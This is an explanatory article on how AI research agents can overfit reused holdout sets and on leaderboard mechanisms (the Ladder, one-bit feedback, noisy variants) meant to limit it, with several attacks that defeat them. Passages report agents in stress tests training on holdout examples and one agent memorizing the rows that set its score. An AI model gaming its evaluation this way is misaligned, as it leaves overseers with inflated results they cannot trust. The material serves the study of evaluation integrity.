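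Average hidden-test scores kept rising through the whole period. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, about 79% of runs still improved after the twelfth hour. This is evidence against heavy overtuning in the typical run, although an average can hide runs that got worse. Bespoke Labs shows one such run, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was speeding up text generation on ordinary processors. At one point, its validation score reached a new high while its hidden-test score fell.

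Models that submitted more often did not do better. The correlation between a model's average number of submissions and its hidden-test result was −0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only one data point per model. The number of submissions understates how much searching some agents did, because Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 sometimes compared several variants on their own validation data before submitting one.

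Bespoke Labs also compares validation and hidden-test results for each model, and warns that a gap between them does not prove overfitting. The hidden test may be harder, and the highest validation score is partly luck.

In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), agents repeatedly revise an AI system and check it on validation tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.2% on validation problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, but 50.8% on the 2026 test problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 63.3%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 8.4-point drop amounts to two or three problems. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-6 Astra had the best validation score but scored only 13.5% on the test, compared with 22.4% for Kimi K3. These reversals show that a validation lead is a poor guide to the winner on these tasks, but not whether the cause was adaptation,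 small test sets or a difference in difficulty.

### The human record

People have been reusing test sets for much longer, and the results are more reassuring than the theory. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image-recognition benchmark, following the original collection procedures as closely as possible. Existing models lost accuracy on the new images but ranked in nearly the same order. If years of reuse had favoured models that fitted the old test images, the later, higher-scoring models should have lost the most, but they did not. The paper attributed the loss mainly to slightly harder images.

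Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for the same problem on Kaggle, where competitors repeatedly see their scores on a public test set during the competition. According to Schneider and colleagues, the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

A Kaggle team that submits five times a day for three months makes 450 queries, while an agent that finishes an experiment every five minutes on a single processor makes about 26,000 in the same time. If the agent's candidates behaved as though they were fixed in advance, its margin of error would be only about 1.2 times the team's. The coin-tossing attack would gain far more from the extra queries, with its score on 5,000 yes/no labels rising from about 57% after 450 queries to about 90% after 26,000. The human record and the AIRA2 experiment mostly cover the lower end of this range, where even a deliberate attack gains little.

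Kaggle competitors also have a reason to distrust the public score, because a private test set decides the prizes. An agent told to raise the visible score, like those in Bertran and colleagues' stress test, has no such reason unless its developer gives it one, and it can follow up every small gain without getting bored. Kaggle's scores are also spread over many teams, each of which knows the details of only its own experiments. AIRA2's eight workers put their programs and scores into one shared database, so each new candidate can draw on all eight workers' results.

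## How does the Ladder leaderboard decide what to reveal?

Most of the scores a research agent receives are for candidates it will discard, and an attacker can use those scores as easily as the good ones. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder mechanism to withhold the scores of discarded candidates. The evaluator publishes a new score only when a submission beats the best score so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. The agent can submit any number of times, but few of its submissions produce a new score.

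### The algorithm

The Ladder uses error rates, so lower is better, and 0.25 means that a candidate gets a quarter of the examples wrong. The evaluator first chooses a margin $\eta$, such as 0.05, and sets the published error $R_0$ to infinity. For each submission $f_t$, it then

1. computes the error $R_S(f_t)$ on the holdout set $S$;
2. checks whether $R_S(f_t) < R_{t-1} - \eta$;
3. if so, rounds $R_S(f_t)$ to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publishes the result as $R_t$;
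4. if not, publishes $R_{t-1}$ again.

Here is the rule at work on seven submissions, with a margin of 0.05:

| Submission | Holdout error | Has to be below | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | (no limit) | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.291 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.262 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.241 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.335 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.204 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.172 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The agent sees only the last column. Submission 5 is the worst of the seven and submission 6 is the best up to that point, but the agent gets the same answer for both. Submission 3 is 5.6 points better than submission 1 and still changes nothing, because the evaluator compares it with the published 0.30, not the actual 0.318.

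Rounding also makes the required improvement vary, from half the margin to one and a half times the margin. Submission 4's error rounds up to 0.25, so an improvement of just over 4.1 points would change the published error again. Submission 7's error rounds down to 0.15, so the next candidate has to improve on it by more than 7.2 points.

### Leaderboard error

Blum and Hardt measure the accuracy of such a rule by its leaderboard error. If $b_t$ is the lowest population error among the first $t$ candidates, the leaderboard error over $k$ submissions is the largest of the differences

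$$|R_1 - b_1|,\ |R_2 - b_2|,\ \ldots,\ |R_k - b_k|.$$ The published 0.25 after submission 5 is a poor description of submission 5. It still counts as accurate if the best of the first five candidates has a population error near 0.25.

This is easier than scoring every candidate accurately. Blum and Hardt cite earlier results that, under a standard assumption about which computations are hard, no efficient method can accurately score more than about $n^2$ adaptively chosen candidates. Their definition avoids this limit because the evaluator doesn't have to reveal anything new about a submission that fails to set a record. The coin-tossing participant, for instance, needs to know which of a thousand bad lists are slightly better than chance, but the Ladder returns the same number for nearly all of them.

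### Counting the transcripts

To prove that the Ladder works, Blum and Hardt count the transcripts it could produce. As before, the union bound applies to an adaptive agent if it covers every candidate the agent might submit under any transcript. They arrange these candidates in a tree, with a branch for each possible answer, and show that the Ladder keeps the tree small.

With exact scores on 10,000 examples, the tree would have up to 10,001 branches at every node, and the union bound would soon be useless. Under the Ladder, most answers repeat the previous one, so the full transcript can be reconstructed from the times at which the published error changed and its new values. Each change lowers the published error by at least $\eta$, and the error can't fall below zero, so there are at most about $1/\eta + 1$ changes however long the agent continues.

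Recording one change takes roughly $\log_2 t$ bits for its position among $t$ submissions and $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits for the new value. With some generous rounding, Blum and Hardt show that

$$B = \left(\frac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\log_2\frac{4t}{\eta}$$

bits are enough to identify any node, so the tree contains at most $2^B$ candidates. The probability that any of them has a holdout error more than $\varepsilon$ away from its population error is then at most

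$$2\cdot 2^B \exp(-2\varepsilon^2 n).$$

If none of them does, the published error is within $\varepsilon + \eta$ of the population error of the best candidate so far. The $\varepsilon$ term covers chance variation in the holdout sample, and the $\eta$ term covers rounding and improvements too small to change the published number.

### What the guarantee amounts to

With 10,000 holdout examples, 1,000 submissions and a margin of 0.05, $B$ is about 358 bits, and 95% confidence requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.112. Adding the margin, the published error is within 16.2 percentage points of the truth. For 1,000 candidates fixed in advance, the margin of error would be 2.3 points. An agent that has cut its error from 25% to 20% could not tell from the Ladder's guarantee whether it had improved.

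The guarantee weakens only slowly as submissions increase. Going from a thousand submissions to a million raises the figure from 16.2 to 19.2 points. Changing the margin would barely improve the guarantee, because 0.05 is already close to the best choice for these numbers.

Some of the 16.2 points come from overcounting the nodes in the tree. The 358-bit encoding allows for about $10^{108}$ nodes, but the published error can only fall, and it has just 21 possible values, from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05. An exact count under these limits gives about $10^{43}$ nodes, which tightens the guarantee to 12.2 points. The remaining looseness is harder to remove because the theorem has to cover an agent that exploits every answer as well as possible.

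Rounding contributes less than one might expect. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves a version of the theorem in which the evaluator publishes the exact holdout error whenever it changes the score. For the example above, this would weaken the guarantee from 16.2 to 18.6 points. Most of the protection comes from changing the score so rarely. (A one-bit ladder goes further and says only that an improvement has occurred.)

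For large holdout sets, the best margin is a compromise. Halving $\eta$ doubles the number of possible changes and so roughly doubles $B$, which makes $\varepsilon$ larger. The two balance when both are of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, and the leaderboard error is then, with high probability,

$$O\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right).$$

Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee a leaderboard error below order $(\log k/n)^{1/2}$, even for candidates fixed in advance. Their argument uses $k$ candidates, one with an error rate slightly below 50% and the rest at exactly 50%. A sufficiently accurate leaderboard would reveal the better candidate, but $n$ examples don't contain enough information to identify it unless its advantage is at least of that order. Ignoring logarithms, halving the leaderboard's error takes eight times as much data under the Ladder's guarantee and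 four times as much under the lower bound.

### A margin that adjusts itself

A fixed margin is awkward in practice. Early in a search, improvements of 5 points may be common, while later an agent may work for days to gain half a point. So Blum and Hardt also give a parameter-free version, which calculates a new margin for each submission. It compares the new candidate with the current best example by example, computes the standard deviation $s$ of the differences in their errors, and requires

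$$R_S(f_t) < R_{t-1} - \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the candidate passes, the evaluator publishes its error to the nearest $1/n$, which for a simple error rate means the exact value.

The margin is small when the two candidates are similar. Suppose they disagree on 4% of the test set, so that one is right and the other wrong on 400 of 10,000 examples. Then $s$ is about 0.2 and the margin is 0.2 points, or 20 examples. The new candidate passes if it is right on at least 211 of those 400 examples. At a disagreement rate of 36%, the margin would be three times as large. Because the candidates mostly get the same examples wrong, this paired test can detect much smaller improvements than a test that treats the two scores as unrelated.

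The rule corresponds to a significance level of about 0.15, so a candidate that is no better than the current best passes about one time in six, provided that the candidate was fixed in advance and the current best's score isn't inflated. Blum and Hardt call their use of the test "primarily heuristic". After the first round, the candidate may depend on the holdout examples, so the usual calculation of the significance level no longer holds. They also apply the test repeatedly without correcting for the number of tries. Their theorem doesn't cover this rule, because its limit on the number of changes requires a fixed margin.

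### The boosting attack and the Kaggle replay

Both of Blum and Hardt's experiments use the parameter-free version. The first is the coin-tossing attack on 4,000 leaderboard labels, which they call a boosting attack. Keeping every list that scores above 50% wouldn't work against the Ladder, because it doesn't publish most of those scores. They therefore strengthened the attack by keeping only the lists that changed the published error. Averaged over five repetitions, the final submission's score was still no further from the truth than the luckiest random list's score would be.

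For a thousand lists, that is about 2.6 points, compared with about 11 points on a leaderboard that publishes every score. The gain is smaller because each record makes the next one less likely, so the number of records grows only as $\log k$ and the attacker has few lists to combine.

Blum and Hardt then replayed a real competition, Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction challenge, in which 200 teams made 1,830 submissions. Kaggle used 3,600 test examples for the public leaderboard and the other 8,400 for the private one. Blum and Hardt could process 1,785 of the submissions, and recalculated both leaderboards with the parameter-free Ladder. In the private top ten, sixth and eighth place swapped. In the public top ten, Kaggle's fifth place dropped to seventh, and its sixth and seventh each moved up one.

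These places are hard to tell apart statistically anyway. When Blum and Hardt compared the public leader with each of the next nine submissions on the private examples, only the eighth and ninth differed significantly after correction for multiple tests.

The replay shows that the Ladder barely changes the ranking of finished submissions. It is weak evidence that the Ladder prevents overfitting, because this competition had little of it. Public errors were, if anything, slightly higher than private ones. The replay also can't show how the teams would have done with less feedback, since they had already used Kaggle's scores to develop these submissions.

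Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder helps explain why people so often reuse test sets without much harm. An analyst who uses the holdout set only to check whether the latest model is well above the previous best is effectively following the Ladder. This explanation doesn't apply to many research agents. The AutoResearch loop keeps any improvement, however small, and an agent that reads 899 old scores before its next experiment is using much more information than the best score so far.

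### Necessity, and two attacks

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, argues that something like the Ladder is inevitable because leaderboards that reveal more fail. If a leaderboard publishes every score, the coin-tossing attack works. If it hides the scores but shows exact ranks, a participant with two accounts can submit two lists that differ in a single label, see which ranks higher, and recover the answer key one label at a time. So a leaderboard has to hide both poor results and small differences. This is a good argument against these two designs, but it doesn't show that the Ladder is the only alternative, since an evaluator can also hide small differences by adding noise.

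Zheng's simplified Ladder drops the separate margin. The evaluator rounds each error to a multiple of $\eta$ and publishes the lowest value so far, so rounding alone hides small improvements. With the seven submissions above, it would have published 0.25 after the third and 0.20 after the sixth. Zheng also tightens the transcript count slightly, removing $n$ from the logarithm. He estimates that a leaderboard error of 0.01 would require a million examples and doubts that many competitions could provide that many. His estimate leaves out constants and the logarithm. When they are included, his inequality requires at least 15 million examples for 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence.

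He also breaks the parameter-free version. The attacker first labels half the examples 1 and the other half 0, then swaps one 1 with one 0 in each later submission. If the swap corrects both labels, the error falls by $2/n$, while the self-adjusting margin for such a small change is only about $1.4/n$, so the published error changes and the attacker keeps the swap. (Correcting a single label would lower the error by $1/n$, which equals the margin, so the published error would not change.) A fixed margin of 0.05 blocks this attack, since correcting two labels in a thousand lowers the error by only 0.002. A research agent that submits programs and never sees the holdout inputs would also struggle to change individual predictions.

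The other attack looks much more like ordinary research. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) tested a Ladder with an adjustable significance level on regression problems, where the goal is to predict a number. The attacker submits a series of models that each use one feature of the data, and keeps the feature from the last model that changed the published error. It then tries that feature with each of the remaining ones in turn, keeps the last pair that brought an improvement, and continues adding features in this way.

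In a simulation with 1,000 features and a leaderboard set of about 40 examples, ten rounds of this took nearly 10,000 submissions and reduced the published mean squared error to about 0.4. None of the features was related to the outcome, so the true error was around 1. A stricter significance level reduced the overfitting in experiments on Alzheimer's research data.

Blum and Hardt's theorem gives no useful guarantee with 40 examples, so the result doesn't contradict it. But the attack only involves keeping the last change that worked and trying further changes on top of it, which research agents normally do. Chaibub Neto and colleagues respond by publishing a noisier score, averaged over a few random resamples of the holdout set. With ten resamples, the attacker had trouble locating the improvements, but with a hundred it could still find the last one. They acknowledge that submitting the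 same model many times and averaging the scores would defeat the noise, and suggest rejecting duplicates.

### The Shaky Ladder

Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, adds noise to the Ladder in a way that improves the theoretical guarantee. Before comparing a submission with the current record, the evaluator adds one random number to the submission's error and another to the threshold. If the submission passes, the evaluator publishes its error plus a third random number and draws new noise for the next threshold. Otherwise, it repeats the old value. With high probability, the leaderboard error is at most of order

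$$\frac{\log(k)^{2/5}\log(kn)^{1/5}}{n^{2/5}}.$$

The analysis uses differential privacy, a limit on how much any one example can change the probabilities of the answers. In the transcript-counting proof, the statistical error after $B'$ changes to the published score is of order $\sqrt{B'/n}$, ignoring logarithms. With well-chosen noise it is of order $B'^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$, so the evaluator can use a smaller margin and allow more changes.

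For 10,000 examples, $n^{-1/3}$ is 0.046 and $n^{-2/5}$ is 0.025, but the constants cancel this advantage at realistic test-set sizes. With the settings in Hardt's proof, the bound for 10,000 examples and 1,000 submissions is above 1, so it guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1. Hardt notes that he chose these settings to prove the theorem and that they may not suit practical use.

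He also shows that the cube root in the older guarantee isn't just an artefact of the proof. Random lists soon stop setting records under the Ladder, but an attacker can get around this if it already knows the labels of some easy examples. It first gets these wrong on purpose. Each time it submits a new random list for the remaining examples, it also corrects enough easy ones to lower the total error by more than the margin, so the evaluator publishes a new score. The attacker then subtracts the easy examples' known contribution to get the random list's score.

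With a margin of $\eta$, the attacker can get roughly $1/\eta$ of these scores before it has no errors left to correct. A majority vote based on them gains about $\sqrt{1/(\eta n)}$. A larger margin reduces this gain but makes the leaderboard coarser, and the best compromise is again of order $n^{-1/3}$. Hardt proves that this limit applies to every "faithful" leaderboard, meaning one whose new scores are usually within $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ of the holdout error.

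He counts both earlier Ladders as faithful, but the fixed-margin version, as Blum and Hardt first wrote it, doesn't strictly meet the definition. It rounds scores to multiples of the margin $\eta$, which can move a score by 2.5 points when $\eta$ is 0.05, while faithfulness allows only half a point on 10,000 examples. Rounding probably wouldn't stop the attack, because the attacker could place the known part of the error at the midpoint between two multiples, so that the published value shows whether the random list did better or worse than chance.

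Hardt simulated the ordinary coin-tossing attack with noise added to every answer. Noise with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{n}$, less than his theorem called for, mostly neutralized the attack. With 10,000 examples, that standard deviation is still 3 percentage points, larger than many of the improvements an agent would look for.

Hardt conjectures that a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ is possible. Proving this would be difficult because the attacker's trick of shifting the error can also turn a leaderboard into a method for answering general adaptive questions about the data. Any leaderboard with a rate better than $n^{-2/5}$ would therefore improve on the best general methods known in 2017.

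### More than one ranking

The Ladder's protection also depends on having a single score to improve. Suppose a leaderboard has two criteria, the error rates on two tasks, and users can weight them as they like. Candidates with errors of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) can each set a record in turn, the second under equal weights and the third when only the second task counts. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the number of such records can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. At a fixed accuracy, the test set needed for $k$ submissions grows as $\log k$ if the number of criteria stays the same, but as $\sqrt{k}$ once there are on the order of $\log k$ criteria. The $\sqrt{k}$ rate is the same as if the evaluator had to answer every adaptive question accurately.

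They tested this with a coin-tossing attack on public language-model benchmarks. Each random submission sends each question to one of two existing models, chosen by coin toss, and the final submission takes a majority vote of the random choices that the feedback favoured. On HELM Capabilities, which has five tasks, the attacker made 32,768 random submissions. When the leaderboard published only new records in the average score, the final submission was a false winner in 56% of trials, ranking first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. The rate was 93% when the leaderboard published each submission's task scores unless an earlier one had scored at least as high on all five tasks.

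Requiring an improvement of more than half a percentage point reduced the false-winner rate from 56% to 8.4% with the single score, but only from 93% to 67% with the task scores. Allouah and Duchi found that larger margins lowered the rates further. However, larger margins can also hide real improvements and make the published scores less accurate.

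## Can agents still search when each submission earns only a yes or no?

Blum and Hardt replayed a finished Kaggle competition, so they could not see how the teams would have done with less feedback. Bertran and colleagues tested this on research agents by running them on the same tasks with full scores and with only a yes or no, then comparing the resulting models on data not used in the search.

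### The one-bit ladder

The evaluator fixes two limits before the run, a number of queries $T$ and a number of improvements $K$. It also keeps a private record of the lowest holdout error so far, $r^*$, which starts at infinity. For each candidate $h_t$, it

1. computes the candidate's holdout error $r_t$;
2. replies "improved" if $r_t < r^*$, and makes $r_t$ the new record;
3. replies "not improved" otherwise;
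4. stops the run after $T$ queries or $K$ improvements, whichever comes first.

The seven submissions that illustrated the Ladder had errors of 0.318, 0.291, 0.262, 0.241, 0.335, 0.204 and 0.172. The one-bit ladder would answer yes to all of them except the fifth, while the Ladder, with its margin of 0.05, changed its published error only three times. The one-bit version accepts smaller improvements, even of a single example, but does not reveal their size.

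Without a margin, the rule needs its cap on improvements. Otherwise an attacker could recover the answer key by changing one yes/no label at a time, as on a leaderboard that shows exact ranks. If the attacker started from random guesses, about half the changes would be improvements, so a cap of seven would end the attack after a dozen or so labels.

### Deriving the margin of error

The best model after $j$ improvements depends on the holdout set only through the timing of those improvements. The first query always counts as one, because there is no record to beat. The other $j-1$ can fall anywhere among the remaining $T-1$ queries, so the number of possible transcripts is

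$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}.$$

As in Blum and Hardt's proof, the union bound covers one model for each transcript. Bertran and colleagues divide the 5% failure probability equally among the improvements, which makes $\delta_j = 0.05/K$, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}.$$

They allowed 50 queries and seven improvements. On 5,000 examples, the margins are:

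| Improvement | Possible transcripts | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

All seven margins hold at once with 95% confidence. For 50 candidates fixed in advance, the margin would be 2.8 points, so adaptivity adds less than 2 points to the margin here. The same kind of count would give a margin of about 20 points if the agent saw 50 exact scores, and about 6 points if it saw yes-or-no replies with no cap on improvements.

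Allowing more queries adds little to the margin as long as the cap on improvements stays in place. With 1,000 queries and seven improvements, the last margin would be 6.4 points. The evaluator has to choose both limits in advance. If it saw the transcript first and then chose the smallest limits that fit, the margin would not account for other transcripts that could have occurred.

This bound counts transcripts to avoid requiring that each candidate be independent of the data that scores it, so Sun and colleagues are wrong to list this work among methods whose guarantees need that independence. But they are right that the bound doesn't make every accepted change a real improvement. It limits the error in each best model's score, but if two models fixed in advance are equally good, the second still earns a yes almost half the time.

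### The tighter binomial form

Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the worst case, an accuracy of 50%, where right and wrong answers vary the most. At 94% accuracy the standard deviation is about half as large. For classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues use a bound that takes this into account. If $\hat p$ is the accuracy on the holdout set, the interval contains every population accuracy $\mu$ for which

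$$\hat p\ln\frac{\hat p}{\mu}+(1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-\mu}\;\le\;\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{n}.$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly $\mu$ fits the observed accuracy. It is zero at $\mu = \hat p$ and grows in both directions, so each end of the interval can be found by bisection. The resulting margin is roughly the Hoeffding margin multiplied by $2\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$.

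For the final CIFAR-10 model, which is 94% accurate on 5,000 examples, the binomial form gives an interval from 2.5 points below the score to 2.0 above it, instead of 4.7 either way. The lower side is wider because measured accuracy varies more when the true accuracy is closer to 50%. At 66% accuracy, the binomial form barely narrows the interval.

### Eight tasks, with scores and without

Each agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus working through Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in the same keep-or-undo loop as AutoResearch. Runs on graphics processors were limited to 5 to 10 minutes each. The prompt was neutral: "Try a range of approaches. Let the metric decide."

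Five of the tasks were classification. The other three were training a small language model on WikiText-103, an image generator on CIFAR-100, and a reward model, which predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The holdout set was outside the agent's workspace, and a separate program returned either a score or one bit. A final test set, usually of the same size, stayed unused until the run was over. (Bertran and colleagues call this one the holdout.)

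They ran each condition three times per task. On the final test sets, the one-bit agents matched or slightly beat the full-score agents on all eight tasks. The paper presents this comparison as curves, with the mean and range of the three runs, so it offers no exact differences. Its discussion is a little more cautious and speaks of "little to no" loss. For the classification tasks, it does give figures for the final one-bit models:

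| Task | Holdout examples | Improvements | Holdout accuracy | Binomial margin | Hoeffding margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression (synthetic) | 20,000 | 7 | 74.9% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Folktables (income) | 50,000 | 7 | 81.9% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 20,000 | 4 | 94.3% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 7 | 66.0% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7 | 93.9% | 2.5 | 4.7 |

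The margins are in percentage points, and the binomial column gives the wider side. ImageNet accuracy is low because the agents had to train from scratch in ten minutes. The three other tasks have no such guarantee because the bound requires each example's error to be between 0 and 1, and their error measures have no upper limit.

Holdout and final-test accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, which was within the guaranteed margins. The margins were also narrow enough to certify that the best models were more accurate than early ones, so the search made progress overall. Successive improved models usually score too close together for the margins to separate them.

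Bertran and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal is coarse. The agent chooses among very different strategies, and the better one often wins by a large enough margin that a yes or no can identify it. Everything the holdout set contributes to a model at the seventh improvement fits in 24 bits, which is enough to give each of 14 million possible transcripts its own number. By comparison, fifty exact scores on 5,000 examples could carry about 600 bits.

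The agents with full scores didn't overfit either. Their holdout and final-test results stayed close on all eight tasks. The experiment therefore measures how much one-bit feedback hinders the search, but it can't show whether that feedback prevents overfitting in practice. One-bit feedback still gave the evaluator a much stronger guarantee against overfitting.

### Strategies in 32 tokens

A companion experiment limited the information passed on from the search instead of the feedback given during it. One agent saw full scores and explored each task for up to several hundred iterations. A second agent read the first agent's logs and best script, then summarized the strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens (word fragments). A third agent, the reproducer, received only this summary and the training data. It could make up to three attempts and was told not to try alternative settings.

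Some summaries were in ordinary English, such as one for SST-2 that named a pretrained language model, an optimizer, a learning rate and a batch size. Others were barely readable shorthand for about 30 design choices.

The reproducer passed if its holdout result was within a relative 5% of the explorer's. With either 64 or 32 tokens, it passed at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. In a separate test on WikiText-103, performance held up with 16 tokens but dropped sharply with 8, when the summary no longer had room for the batch size and two details of the network.

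The 5% threshold is generous for some tasks. Bertran and colleagues also gave some reproducers a blank summary, and those reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first model. They averaged 79.2% on the final test set for Folktables and 91.1% for SST-2. The best one-bit models scored 81.9% and 94.3% on the holdout set, only about 3.5% better in relative terms. If the full-score models were similar, reproducers with a blank summary would have passed at every checkpoint on these two tasks, which account for eight of the 38 successes. Gene expression is a better test, because reproducers with a blank summary reached only 61.8% there.

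The formal guarantee for a reproduced model is also weak. It has to hold for every possible string of tokens, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 holdout examples, a 32-token summary has a margin of almost 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, since the summaries use a tiny part of the available language. They use the token limit as a practical measure of how simple a strategy is.

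### Reproduction as a test for overfitting

If a model owes its score to quirks of the holdout set, a reproducer that never sees this set should fail to match the score. To check this, Bertran and colleagues needed agents that overfitted, so they ran the stress test in which agents could read the holdout examples. For example, they cut CIFAR-10's holdout set from 5,000 images to 200 and corrupted 10% of the labels, and on ImageNet they left five images for each of 100 classes. They also claimed in the prompt that earlier agents had done very well and urged the agent to keep trying to improve.

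Some agents mixed the holdout examples into the training data, while others fine-tuned on them at the end. At 38 checkpoints, the holdout result was more than 10% better than the final-test result, and reproducers with 128-token summaries missed the 5% threshold at all of them. They also missed it at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints.

All 38 cases were easy to catch, because when the holdout score is more than 10% better than the final-test score, a reproducer that performs about as well as the explorer on new data will automatically be more than 5% behind. The result does confirm that the summaries didn't carry the advantage over to the reproducer. But all of this overfitting came from training on the examples themselves, so the result is weak evidence that the test would detect overfitting that builds up more slowly through scores.

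How far an agent goes to raise its score also depends on the model and the prompt. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, one of two agents memorized the rows that determined its score, while the other held back even when that lowered its score. The memorizing stopped after the researchers added a paragraph to the prompt saying there was a held-out split. Bertran and colleagues used only Claude Opus, so their results may not hold for other models.

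### Could the agents have checked their own work?

The agents in the one-bit condition had between 20,000 and 1.28 million training examples on most tasks, and could run any code on them. They could set some examples aside, score candidates on them privately and submit only the promising ones. An agent that does this still gets full scores, computed on its own data.

Other research agents routinely guide their search with their own validation data. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a study of AI agents for scientific research, agents that worked on protein data received only training examples. They chose their own validation data and could use it throughout the search to compare hypotheses, model types and settings.

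Agents can search well without any reply from the evaluator. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) ran a single agent for 24 hours on each of 29 MLE-bench tasks. The agent could register as many submissions as it liked but never learned a test score. The submission it rated highest was on average 1.9 percentile points below the one with the best test score. The gap was 6.8 points for a version that started from scratch with every attempt. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the first agent had the smaller gap because it kept using the same validation code, which made its scores comparable.

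Bertran and colleagues did not test an explorer that gets no replies at all, so it is hard to say how much the one bit contributed. The blank-summary reproducers can't serve as this control because they were not allowed to search. An explorer with no replies might have done just as well on some of these tasks. If so, the practical case for withholding scores would be even stronger where training data is plentiful, but the result would provide little evidence about tasks where the agent has no similar data of its own.

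### What three runs can show

With three runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two averages extends about 2.3 standard deviations of a single run in either direction. If that standard deviation is 1 point, a real loss of 2 points could easily go unnoticed. Three runs is common in this field, and Brilliantov and colleagues complain that studies on MLE-bench rarely use more and that the differences they report can be smaller than the variation between runs. Sun and colleagues were able to do 30 runs for each set size in their experiment with decision-only feedback because their agent used a small language model and quick classifiers.

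Agreement across the eight tasks partly makes up for this. If full scores had a real advantage of half a standard deviation on every task, the one-bit average would still come out ahead on a given task about 27% of the time, but on all eight only about once in 35,000 experiments. This calculation is too favourable if some of the "matches" were small losses. The results are still strong evidence against a large loss common to all the tasks, though they provide only weak evidence about any particular one.

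### Large gains on familiar problems

Yes-or-no feedback works best when the candidates differ a lot. On gene expression, an explorer's first model had a final-test accuracy of 57.3%, and the last model found with yes-or-no feedback had a holdout accuracy of 74.9%. On SST-2, the figures were 90.5% and 94.3%. If a few improvements produced gains of this size, each added an average of at least one percentage point.

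Late in a search, an agent may be looking for gains of a tenth of a point, which is five examples out of 5,000. A yes is then weak evidence of a real improvement, because luck alone often produces a difference that small. A score is just as noisy, but it shows that the gain was tiny, so the agent can retest the change before building on it. A score also distinguishes a near miss from a large drop, and a near miss may be worth combining with another change.

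The experiment hardly reaches this stage. On four of the five classification tasks, the final model under one-bit feedback came at the seventh improvement, when the evaluator stops returning results. An AutoResearch agent that runs 2,000 experiments a week would need either a much higher cap or a new holdout set.

Most of the problems were also old. Seven of the eight data sets are public, and books, papers and code on the internet describe what works on them. An agent that already knows good recipes for CIFAR-10 needs less guidance than one working on an unfamiliar problem.

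Pretraining could also undermine the guarantee, which assumes that the holdout set influences the agent only through the replies. Bertran and colleagues discuss this risk, noting that the explorers improved over many iterations instead of starting with their best model, and that reproducers did worse when the summary got too short. Both observations make it unlikely that the agent knew the best solution from the start, but it could still have known part of it.

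They also cite the small gaps between holdout and final-test results, but these are weaker evidence. For the classification tasks and the reward model, they made the two sets by randomly splitting one evaluation pool. If Claude had memorized examples from the whole pool, or learned recipes that researchers had tuned to that pool over the years, scores on both sets would rise equally and no gap would appear.

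Gene expression is the only task whose data the researchers generated themselves, so pretraining can't explain why one-bit feedback did as well as full scores there too. It also had the largest accuracy gain of the tasks with published figures, so the result can't show how the agents would do on an unfamiliar problem where improvements are small.

### Fifty test cases instead of five thousand

All eight tasks had at least 5,000 holdout examples. Developers who improve the software around an AI agent, such as its prompts and tools, often have far fewer because each test case is a long task. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 programming tasks to guide and select such changes. With 50 tasks, the one-bit ladder's margin at the seventh improvement would be 47 points.

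Wang and colleagues use the same counting argument to compare different replies. On 50 tasks, a yes or no carries at most one bit, an accuracy score almost 6 bits, and a list of which tasks got better or worse results up to 79 bits. They still give their system the accuracy and a partial list after each round, because this shows which changes hold up on tasks the system never sees.

Detailed feedback can make a large difference in this kind of work. *MoMHa* (2026), another system that revises prompts and tools, reached 41% accuracy on a synthetic text-classification problem with only scores as feedback, and 57% with full records of what happened on each example. Adding written summaries to the scores lowered accuracy to 35%. These are the best accuracies reached during the search, so some of the 16-point advantage may be overfitting. The full records probably help by showing which of several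 steps failed. An agent that trains an image classifier can often get such detail from its own training examples rather than from the evaluator.

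## Can an evaluator guarantee that every accepted change is a real improvement?

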